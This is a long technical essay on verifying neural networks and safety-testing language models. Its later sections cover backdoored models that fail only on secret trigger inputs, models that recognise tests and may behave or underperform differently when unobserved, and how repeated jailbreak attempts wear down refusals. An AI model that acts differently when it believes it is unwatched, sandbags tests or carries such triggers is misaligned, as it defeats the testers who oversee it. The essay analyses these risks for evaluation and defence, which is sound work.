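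Improving typical behaviour can even make the worst case worse. Gilmer and colleagues started one such network with all its coefficients in range and continued training. Training kept reducing the network's average loss, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

This geometry probably does not explain adversarial examples in photographs. Random points on a sphere vary equally in all directions, whereas real images vary mostly in a few. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an actual network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry therefore allows much more robust networks with the same error rate. On CIFAR-10, robustness even comes with lower accuracy, since defended networks make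 more errors on unaltered images than undefended ones do.

Bubeck and colleagues point out an easy robust solution to the spheres task, which is to measure a point's distance from the centre. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on the task, even under attack and with a modest amount of training data. The distance bound applies only to classifiers that make errors, and the geometry doesn't force a classifier to make any.

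### Proving that a ball is safe

Many image classifiers alternate linear steps with ReLUs, neurons that output max(0, z) for an input z. If we knew which neurons were on, meaning their inputs were positive, the network would be a linear function, and a linear program could find the worst image in the ball. But 300 neurons have 2^300 (about 10^90) possible on-off patterns.

Deciding whether a ball contains an adversarial example is in NP, because the right on-off pattern of the ReLUs is a certificate that a linear program can check in polynomial time. The problem is also NP-hard, because a ReLU network can encode any 3-SAT formula.

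1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For each clause, one neuron computes max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three literals and a negated variable counts as 1 − x. It outputs 1 if all three literals are false and 0 if at least one is true.
3. For each variable, two neurons compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1.
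4. The network adds up all these quantities. The total is zero for some input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

The question is therefore NP-complete. A single altered image proves that a ball is unsafe, but unless NP equals coNP, some safe balls have no short proof of safety.

Trained networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case, and the leading verifiers exploit this with linear bounds and branching. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u across the ball. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is linear over that range. Otherwise the verifier bounds the neuron's output from above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and from below by αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting these bounds layer by layer gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the network's margin, which is the right label's score minus a wrong label's score.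 A linear function is easy to minimise over a box, and if the minimum is positive for every wrong label, the ball is safe.

If the minimum is negative, the lines may simply be too loose. The verifier then picks a neuron and handles positive and negative inputs as separate cases, in each of which that neuron is exactly linear. For example, take one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

0.2 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.2)

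The margin's smallest value is 0.2, but the lines guarantee only a lower bound of −0.2. Splitting the inputs at x = 0 shows that the minimum is 0.2. For negative x, both neurons output zero and the margin is 0.2. For positive x, the first neuron outputs x and the new line limits the second to 0.8x, so the margin is at least 0.2 + 0.2x. One split was enough here, but with k undecided neurons a verifier may need to check up to 2^k cases.

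Results from the annual verification competition show how many problems this method can settle. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and 11 entered in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

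Some of these problems come from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Verifiers originally needed up to several days for some of its 186 properties and failed to finish others. Three tools now settle all of them within a limit of about two minutes per property. Other problems involve checking whether a controller keeps a drone stable or whether predictions for a power grid respect its physical limits.

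Size alone doesn't determine how hard an image classifier is to verify. The winner settled all 18 problems for a network with 138 million parameters, though in some of them only a single pixel could change. On networks with up to 3.8 million parameters that sort images into 100 categories, it settled 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each. Vision transformers, which combine information from all parts of an image in more complicated ways, were harder. The winner proved 123 of 200 balls safe for transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, with ε of only 1/255. The winning tool's team had assembled the transformer problems, leaving out the easiest balls and those in which an attack had found adversarial examples.

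Each of these verification problems concerns only the ball around one image, so solving it guarantees nothing about new images. CNN-7's certified accuracy of 35.49% comes from separate proofs for 3,549 of the 10,000 images sampled. As a prediction for new images, it is an ordinary statistical estimate from that sample.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require a checkable proof when a tool declares a ball safe. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 transformer balls were safe. It had given ten wrong answers on other problems, and the transformer set is poorly suited to exposing false claims of safety because known adversarial examples were removed from it. *A Formally Verified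 Robustness Certifier* proves its certifier correct, but the CIFAR-10 network trained for that certifier was only 57.7% accurate.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Verification starts from a given network, but finding a robust one may be hard too. Bubeck and colleagues consider four reasons why nobody had done so for images. There might be no robust classifier, finding one might take too many examples or too much computation, or researchers might not yet have found the right algorithm.

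Their first theorem makes it less likely that classifiers lack robustness because they have too few training examples. A modest sample is usually enough to reveal that a classifier isn't robust, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. For 2^1000 candidates, that logarithm is about 693, but the method in the proof compares all 2^1000 candidates.

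Their second theorem shows that computation can be an obstacle. They construct a task in which the data look like Gaussian noise in almost all directions. The two classes are far apart only within a small, hidden set of directions, and even there each class matches many of the averages of Gaussian noise. A classifier that uses the hidden directions withstands large perturbations. A linear rule also separates the classes and is easy to learn, but small perturbations make it misclassify.

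Bubeck and colleagues prove that learning a robust classifier for this task takes exponentially many statistical queries. Each query returns the average of some function over the data, with a small error. Most common learning methods, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, can work from these answers. Gaussian elimination can't, but it solves some problems that would take exponentially many statistical queries, just as it solves linear equations modulo 2 where low-degree polynomials fail. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes a later result that relies on cryptographic assumptions instead. It concerns a task for which an efficient robust classifier exists, but learning one is infeasible.

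These tasks prove that the obstacle can occur, but the robust features of photographs may not be hidden in a similar way. People recognise photographs reliably despite small changes, which suggests that robust classifiers for photographs exist but is little evidence of how hard those classifiers are to learn.

### Training networks to be easy to verify

Engineers can make verification much easier by preparing for it during training. A common technique, interval bound propagation, passes the whole ball through the network and records a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Engineers then compute a worst-case loss from the limits on the final layer and train the network to reduce it. This training favours neurons whose inputs keep the same sign across the ball, and a verifier doesn't need to branch on those neurons.

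Making a network verifiable lowers its accuracy, and the loss grows steeply with the size of the ball. At ε = 2/255, CNN-7 classifies 83.54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04%. At 8/255, a separately trained network gets 57.19% and 35.49%.

Ladner and colleagues also report results for a wider version of CNN-7. At 2/255, the wider network is more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy is lower, at 60.28%. The verifier runs out of time on 14.33% of images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. If all the unfinished cases were safe, the wider network would be robust on 74.61% of images and the narrower one on 72.62%. The wider network may therefore be both more accurate and more robust but harder to certify, which is consistent with the rule that good behaviour and hard certification go together. At 8/255, however,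 widening the network changes accuracy by less than a percentage point, and the share of unfinished cases stays at 1.3%.

Two recent papers try to reduce the burden of verification with distillation, in which a network learns to imitate a teacher. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* both use a teacher that resists attacks to train a student that a verifier can check. The second paper reports gains comparable to the best recent advances, though with extra time for training or verification.

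### Randomised smoothing

A different approach obtains guarantees from samples by changing the classifier. Take any classifier f, add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, and record the label. The smoothed classifier g outputs the label that f gives most often under such noise. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if f gives label A with probability p above one half, g outputs A for every image within a straight-line distance of

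radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The argument has four steps.

1. Moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy images with it. The old and new clouds overlap, so the probability of A can't drop suddenly.
2. The drop is largest when the images that f labels A are exactly those on one side of a flat boundary, and the move goes straight toward that boundary. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about distinguishing two distributions.
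3. Along the direction of the move, the noise is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. For the A side to have probability p, the boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original image.
4. After the move, the remaining distance is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) − r, so label A has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Nobody knows p exactly, but sampling gives a lower bound. Suppose f gives label A to all of 100,000 noisy copies of an image. For a lower bound with 99.9% confidence, we solve p^100,000 = 0.001, which gives about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.9.

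That is the best possible outcome for 100,000 samples. If p were only 0.9, the radius would be 0.64. More samples help very little, since a million unanimous samples give a radius of 2.2, and a radius of 3 takes about seven billion. A larger σ increases the radius in proportion but also obscures the image. Noise of 0.5 is already severe on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

For CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.9 would cover the entire ball at ε = 8/255, because the ball's corners are 1.74 from its center. Larger images have more pixels, so small changes to each pixel add up to a greater distance. For an image with 150,528 values, the same radius covers only a ball with ε of about 1.25/255.

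On the spheres task, 20 million clean tests could not rule out errors a short distance away, because an ordinary network's label can change abruptly between tested points. Averaging over noise limits how fast the probability of each label can change, so samples taken around one image also carry information about nearby images. Because the certifier generates the noise itself, the samples are independent and come from the right distribution, two assumptions that often fail in testing.

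Smoothing's guarantee is only probabilistic, since the sampling has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating p. The guarantee also covers only g, which has to run f many times for every image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a faster variant for small devices, but its experiments still use up to 100,000 samples.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

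When a network's robustness has not been proved, its measured robustness depends on who attacks it and how. Most attacks follow the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples, for example by rounding pixel values or adding a random step. Standard attacks then fail, and the network appears robust. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account and might replace the rounding with a smooth approximation or average the gradient over many random draws.

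Many defences that had withstood a fixed set of attacks failed once someone designed an attack for them. Gilmer and colleagues list an early form of distillation and several methods for detecting adversarial examples among the failures. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that designers who ran such adaptive attacks on their own defences often did no better, because other researchers later found stronger ones. AutoAttack was developed in response to this experience. Its developers applied it to more than 50 defended models and found that published figures had overestimated robustness, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

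AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so engineers can end up with defences that work better against it than against other attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore invite adaptive attacks on the networks in their public ranking, the source of Bunzel's 75.28%. Small changes to the procedure also affect the scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of the four attacks and tests only a quarter of the images, which makes its scores about half a point higher than those in the ranking.

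The network that scores 75.28% uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a step added after training to suppress small variations in a network's internal signals. *MeanSparse* also reports an adaptive attack, designed against this step and tested on a smaller network. The attack lowered accuracy more than a standard one did, although some of the benefit remained. Further attacks on the large network could likewise lower its score but cannot raise it.

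## Language models that fail only on rare inputs: the limits of outside testing

A verifier for an image classifier can read the network's weights, whereas someone who tests a language model from outside usually sees only its inputs and outputs. These are enough to measure typical behaviour, but they reveal little about failures that depend on a condition that test inputs almost never meet.

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out how much risk can stay hidden when a model behaves exactly like a safe one except on inputs that meet a hidden condition. A share ε of test inputs meets the condition, and so does a larger share δ of inputs in deployment. One of Srivastava's examples is a driverless car that engineers test with hardly any snow and then sell to someone in a snowy region.

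For simplicity, suppose the model always fails when the condition holds and never otherwise. Its failure probability is then ε in testing, say 1 in 100,000, and δ in deployment, say 10%.

### What outputs alone can show

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 random test inputs. With probability (1 − ε)^10,000, or about 90%, none of them meets the condition. The safe model and the suspect one then produce identical records, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. But their true failure probabilities in deployment are 0 and 10%, so the two errors add up to at least 10 percentage points. For at least one of the models, the average error is therefore about 4.5 points or more. With m tests, the general bound is

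δ · (1 − ε)^m / 2

Srivastava's proof gives δ · (1 − ε)^m / 4, or 2.3 points here, because it loses a factor of two along the way.

This bound for random testing follows from elementary facts about rare events. It combines the calculation behind the rule of three with the change of distribution that made the Pentium's error rate on random operands misleading. Srivastava's formula for detecting the condition is the rule of three.

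A tester who thinks of snow can simply test in snow, so Srivastava also considers adaptive testers, who choose each input in light of earlier answers. Here a random-looking function scatters the condition over a share ε of all possible inputs. Whichever input the tester picks next, it meets the condition with probability ε, so m inputs find a failure with probability at most mε. The average error for some model of this kind is at least

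ε · (1 − mε) / 4

With the same ε and 10,000 tests, the bound is about 2 in a million. It is so small because a condition scattered at random is as rare in deployment as in testing, as Srivastava acknowledges. The bound does show that choosing tests cleverly doesn't help against failures without a pattern, but not that an adaptive tester could miss a failure that is common in use.

Srivastava uses cryptography to show how failures can escape outside testing. Suppose a model fails only on inputs that carry a valid 128-bit code, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A random input carries a valid code with probability 2^-128, so a trillion random tests would have only about a 3 × 10^-27 chance of finding one. If every input in deployment carries a valid code, though, the model fails every time. Like quiet planting in random matrices, this construction makes a bad instance look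 ordinary to every efficient test. The cryptographic bound therefore shows that a model can fail on every input in use even when finding a failure is infeasible, which counting rare events can't show.

The proof needs a stronger assumption than the one it makes, however. It relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without the key. Anyone who can compute the function can make valid codes, so Srivastava has to assume that the tester can't compute it. Even then, some of the function's outputs may be easy to guess. RSA, the best-known function of this type, leaves the number 1 unchanged whatever the key. The theorem has to assume that nobody can predict a valid code without the key, which cryptographers believe is true of some standard functions. Researchers have shown that someone could deliberately plant a backdoor with this kind of protection, but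 Srivastava cautions that the bounds don't imply that ordinary training produces such models.

### Probing the model's internals

A tester with access to the model's internals can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the hidden condition holds. The probe can be useful even if it makes mistakes.

Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the condition holds and when it doesn't, and that 100 of 10,000 deployment inputs meet the condition. The probe flags 90 of those and 990 of the other 9,900, or 10.8% of all inputs. Subtracting the 10% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.8 (the sum of the two accuracies, minus one) gives the correct share, 1%. By a standard bound, about 29,000 deployment inputs are enough to estimate this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and nobody has to judge the model's outputs on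 them.

Srivastava's theorem goes further and uses the probe to estimate the failure probability in deployment. For an error of at most r with confidence 1 − η, it asks for

18 · ln(12/η) / (γ²r²)

inputs from testing and as many from deployment, where γ is the 0.8 from the example. An accuracy of one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million of each. But if someone can judge the model's outputs on deployment inputs, simply averaging about 18,400 of those judgements gives the same accuracy without a probe.

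The proof of this theorem is also wrong. In the example, 90 of the 1,080 flagged inputs lead to failures, a rate of 8.3%. Srivastava's formula should convert this to the failure rate among inputs that meet the condition, which is 100%, but it gives 9.4%. The last line of the derivation drops a factor equal to the share of inputs that meet the condition. The sample count is also too optimistic. If 1 test input in 100,000 meets the condition, 1.5 million test inputs contain only about 15 that do. The estimate of how often the condition occurs is sound and is the useful part of the result.

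### Models that recognise tests

The hidden condition that triggers failure can be that an input doesn't look like a test. This can happen without anyone planting a secret key, and it automatically makes ε small and δ large.

Testers treat a model's behaviour in tests as a sample of its behaviour in deployment. If test and deployment conditions differ in a known way, such as the amount of snow, testers can correct for it by giving the snowy tests more weight. But if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the tests it recognises contain no examples of its other behaviour, so reweighting them doesn't help. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure put the failure probability below 0.03%, but only for inputs that the model takes for tests. If it mistakes one test in ten for real use, only about 1,000 tests are evidence about real use, and the bound there is 0.3% at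 best. If it mistakes one in 1,000, about ten tests remain and the bound is 26%. As a model gets better at recognising tests, it can therefore fail fewer of them while the results provide less evidence about its behaviour in real use.

This is a problem only if models can recognise tests and act on that recognition. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition by asking 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 deployment transcripts. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. A 2025 study by Needham and others, using different transcripts, found scores of up to 0.83 overall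 and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The best model in that study was still worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

These scores measure what models can do when prompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on which model wrote the real transcripts, a factor that accounts for about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

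Models' outputs also include unprompted remarks about being tested. In tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs included reasoning about being tested. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80%. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models.

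A model may detect that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models with downloadable weights, and in all six the internal activity differed between test and deployment prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counted the language model Beam's remarks about being tested, both in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The report adds that an absence of remarks doesn't show that the model is unaware.

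### What recognition changes

Developers have already lost some evidence because models can detect tests. In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explained that the model had often generated statements that it was being tested, and that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

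Researchers can test whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test by suppressing that recognition and running the test again. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites an experiment in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, weakening internal signals associated with tests and monitoring. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings, the model then cooperated more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Its rate of misaligned behaviour was still lower than that of two earlier Claude models tested without the intervention.

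Other studies find small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models that measured the compliance gap, the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it doesn't. Only five models had a gap above 1%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and others added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and the answers changed little or not at all.

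Results from changing internal signals are also hard to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the signals for "this is a test" and "I should refuse" may overlap. Changing the test signals could then change refusals directly, even if the model's recognition of tests played no part.

The direction of the bias can vary too. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities. The evidence doesn't show that current models generally turn harmful when they believe nobody is testing them. But a tester can't assume the effect is small for a new model and has to measure it before using test results to predict behaviour in deployment.

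### The argument that nobody can verify alignment

Reading a model's weights avoids the limits on outside testing, but several authors argue from complexity theory that it can't produce a general guarantee either. An aligned model has to behave as people intend on every input, and verifying a property over all inputs is NP-complete even for simple neural networks. For programs in general, Rice's theorem shows that verifying any non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every program.

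*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that a verifier can't be sound, complete and fast all at once, although any two are possible. A complete verifier certifies every aligned system, and a fast one runs in polynomial time.

The first of Agarwal's two theorems, that a sound and complete verifier can't be fast, rests on well-established results. Agarwal notes that undecidability doesn't apply to today's language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision.

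Agarwal's second theorem is that a sound and fast verifier can't be complete, because it can examine only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates it with a classifier that outputs 1 for every number above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests outside the range from 0.04 to 0.06 can't distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. But a verifier that receives the classifier can read θ, and even a tester without access to θ could tell the two apart with one test at 0.05. The theorem therefore limits only testers who rely on input-output queries. Agarwal claims that this barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, but in that case a fast algorithm could verify these networks from their weights.

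*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers a larger collection of proofs, of uneven quality. One shows that verifying safety is coNP-complete, by constructing a system that is safe exactly when a given logic formula is true for every assignment. This argument is standard and correct for systems with m input bits if the permitted error rate is below 2^-m. Yao applies it to a requirement of one error in a billion, which is below 2^-m only if m is at most 29, and a computer can test all 540 million inputs of that length. For longer inputs, three billion random tests without an error would support the requirement with 95% confidence. Running that many tests is expensive, but the number needed doesn't grow with m.

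Two of Yao's other proofs fail. The first is meant to show that safe networks have zero volume among all possible networks, so a random choice would never find one. But the proof measures safety by a margin that changes continuously with the weights. A network whose margin is larger than required therefore stays safe under any small enough change to its weights, so the safe networks have positive volume. The conclusion also fits poorly with Yao's own experiment, in which 0.372% of 50,000 random systems met a safety threshold. The second proof is meant to show that for any list of alignment techniques, some system defeats them all. A technique that replaces the system with one that refuses every request is a counterexample.

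Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, proves that deciding whether a set of ambiguous rules has a consistent reading is NP-complete. The proof is correct, but it restates 3-SAT, treating each ambiguous term as a variable with two possible meanings. The result is about the rules, not whether a model obeys them. Young also infers that an AI system that answers quickly can't have checked its rules completely. This doesn't follow for short lists of rules, since 20 ambiguous terms have only about a million combinations of meanings, few enough to check quickly.

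*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how many messages people and AI systems must exchange to agree on how good outcomes are. In general, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of possible task states, which can be enormous. This result is a limit on reaching agreement and doesn't bound the work of verifying a finished model.

### Models built to be checked

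Even a flawless hardness proof would leave a gap in the argument, because "worst case" has two meanings. A worst-case guarantee covers every input to one model, whereas the hardness results cover every model a verifier might receive. Some models may be impossible to check in practice, but a developer doesn't have to build one. The corrected Pentium's division table, for instance, is easy to check. A sound verifier can return "don't know" for models it can't check, and developers who want a certificate can design their models so that it can check them.

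*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes building systems from components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, so that every resulting system has the property too. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) shows that specific systems can be verified despite a general impossibility result. It proves that no algorithm can determine, for any two programs of a certain kind, how long the test inputs must be for agreement on them to guarantee agreement on all inputs. But the paper also extracts small, discrete controllers from trained neural networks and verifies them. The guarantee extends to the networks themselves only under further conditions.

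Yao anticipates part of this reply, arguing that average behaviour offers little reassurance because capable systems will search for the edge cases where safeguards fail. That is a good reason to want a guarantee covering every input, but it doesn't show that a particular model is hard to verify. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that the hardness results leave room for restricted systems and narrow goals. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly concedes that its theorem shows only that some specifications are intractable.

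The reply leaves verification possible, but doesn't show that anyone can achieve it for a capable language model. The image classifier CNN-7 lost much of its accuracy when engineers trained it to be easy to verify, and the controllers in *Differentiable Exact Learning* are far simpler than a language model. A verifier also needs a precise statement of what to prove. A divider must return the correct quotient, but nobody has a comparable definition of harmless advice. One proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a formal safety specification with a mathematical model of the world and a verifier. Großmann points out that its guarantees would hold only as far as the specification and the world model are right.

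## Language models under repeated jailbreak attempts

Nobody can yet prove that a capable language model will refuse every harmful request, but testers can measure how hard it is to get past its refusals. They take a list of harmful requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon, and make N jailbreak attempts on each. An automated judge, usually another language model, decides which answers are harmful. The attack success rate after N attempts is the share of requests for which at least one attempt gets a harmful answer.

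The rate depends on the number of attempts, N, even when the attacker changes nothing between them, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with downloadable weights on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always using its most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

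### Equally safe on one attempt

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The model then resists all N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. But p differs between requests, so the share of requests that the model resists after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N across requests.

A Beta distribution is a convenient model of how p varies across requests. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). When a is small, p is very close to zero for many requests. The share of requests that resist N attempts can be derived in four steps.

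1. For a randomly chosen request, the model resists one attempt with probability b/(a + b).
2. Requests that have survived some attempts tend to be the harder ones. After i failed attempts, the model resists the next one with probability (b + i)/(a + b + i).
3. Multiplying these probabilities for i from 0 to N − 1 gives [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + N)/Γ(a + b + N)], where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.
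4. For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−a). The share of requests still resisting is therefore about a constant times N^(−a).

This is a power law, which falls far more slowly than an exponential. The exponent is a because the requests for which all N attempts fail are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and the fraction of a Beta distribution below 1/N shrinks in proportion to N^(−a).

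Two hypothetical models, A and B, both fail on 1% of single attempts. Across requests, p follows a Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution for model A and a Beta(0.05, 4.95) distribution for model B. The table also includes a model for which p is exactly 1% on every request.

| Attempts per request | p always 1% | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 15% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 78% | 24% |
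| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 99.3% | 46% |

The median request's p is about 0.5% in model A and about one in eight million in model B. Model B's failures come mostly from a few requests that it answers readily. A tester who makes one attempt per request can't tell the models apart, no matter how many requests are on the list.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The power law doesn't require an exact Beta distribution. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, it appears exactly when the density of p behaves like p^(a−1) near zero. They also examined attack data that Hughes and others collected on 159 requests. For each request, resistance fell exponentially, as the calculation predicts, while the average for most models followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average resistance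 fell faster than any power law. Every request to it had succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average's fall.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution to forecast the effect of many attempts from a few. Their method, SABER, makes n attempts on each request, estimates a and b from the number of successes, and then extends the measured curve:

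resistance after N attempts ≈ resistance after n attempts × (n/N)^a

For example, if a model resists 20% of requests after 100 attempts and a is 0.5, it should resist 20% × √0.1, or about 6%, after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests across 12 combinations of three kinds of attack, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The largest error was 6.05 points, where it predicted 82.54% and the true rate was 88.59%.

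The simpler comparison method estimates p for each request as its observed success rate, and it was off by 12.04 points on average. It treats a request that resisted all 100 attempts as unbreakable, although by the rule of three p could still be as high as 3%. SABER avoids this mistake by using the other requests to estimate how many of the unbroken ones are breakable but hard to break.

The number of attempts also affects which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the other.

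Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly with more attempts when a is small, because (n/N)^a stays close to 1, although they write at one point that it grows quickly. Model B, with an a of 0.05, is therefore the one whose risk grows slowly.

### The safest requests shape the curve

The power law requires some requests to have a p arbitrarily close to zero. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) studied what happens when a strong attack removes such requests. They describe each request by P, the probability that a single answer is safe, and use "the upper edge" of P's distribution to mean the highest value P can approach.

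If the upper edge is 1, some requests are almost perfectly safe, and resistance falls as a power law. If it is lower, even the safest request has a fixed minimum chance of producing a harmful answer. Write the edge as e^(−μ). Every P is then e^(−μ) times a number R between 0 and 1, so the average of P^k is e^(−μk) times the average of R^k. If the share of requests with R above 1 − ε shrinks like ε^ν, the average of R^k falls as k^(−ν), for the same reason as in the Beta calculation. After k attempts, resistance is therefore proportional to

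k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

The exponential factor eventually dominates. With ν = 0.5, a constant of 1 and an upper edge of 1, 10% of requests still resist after 100 attempts and 3.2% after 1,000. If the attack lowers the edge to 0.99, these fractions fall to 3.7% and about one in 730,000.

Halder and colleagues found both patterns in experiments. Llama-3.2-3B's resistance to a strong attack fell much faster than a power law, whereas the resistance of a stronger model, which they call GPT-4.5 Turbo, stayed close to a power law. According to *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the main trends hold for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and for several attacks and lists of requests.

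Halder and colleagues use a spin glass related to the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem to explain the two patterns. In their model, an answer is a string of plus and minus signs, and the request determines random couplings among groups of signs. Likely answers form clusters, and the researchers label some of the largest clusters unsafe. An attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls answers toward the unsafe clusters. Some requests almost never produce an unsafe answer when the field is weak, but every request has at least some minimum chance of producing one when it is strong.

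This shows that one well-understood random system can produce both patterns, but it is closer to an analogy than an explanation of how language models fail. The formula above follows from the upper edge alone, without any spin glass, so data that fit it don't show that language models have such clusters. Halder and colleagues present the model as a simplification that makes the mathematics manageable and describe its agreement with real models as qualitative. Testing it as an explanation would require identifying the clusters in a language model and checking whether an attack changes their weights as predicted.

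### Does the exponent stay the same?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) also starts from physics but disputes both the power law and the evidence for an exponential phase. In its model, each request has a barrier that an attempt must cross, and barrier heights are roughly normally distributed across requests. This makes p approximately log-normal. A log-normal distribution has fewer values extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution, so the exponent of the power law gradually rises with more attempts.

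Biroli tested this on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For one of them, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of requests not yet jailbroken by a fifth at an exponent of 0.1, and by 99% at an exponent of 2. A forecast that holds the exponent fixed will therefore underestimate the success of an attacker who can make many attempts. Nine of SABER's 12 forecasts were too low, which fits this pattern, although most of the errors were small.

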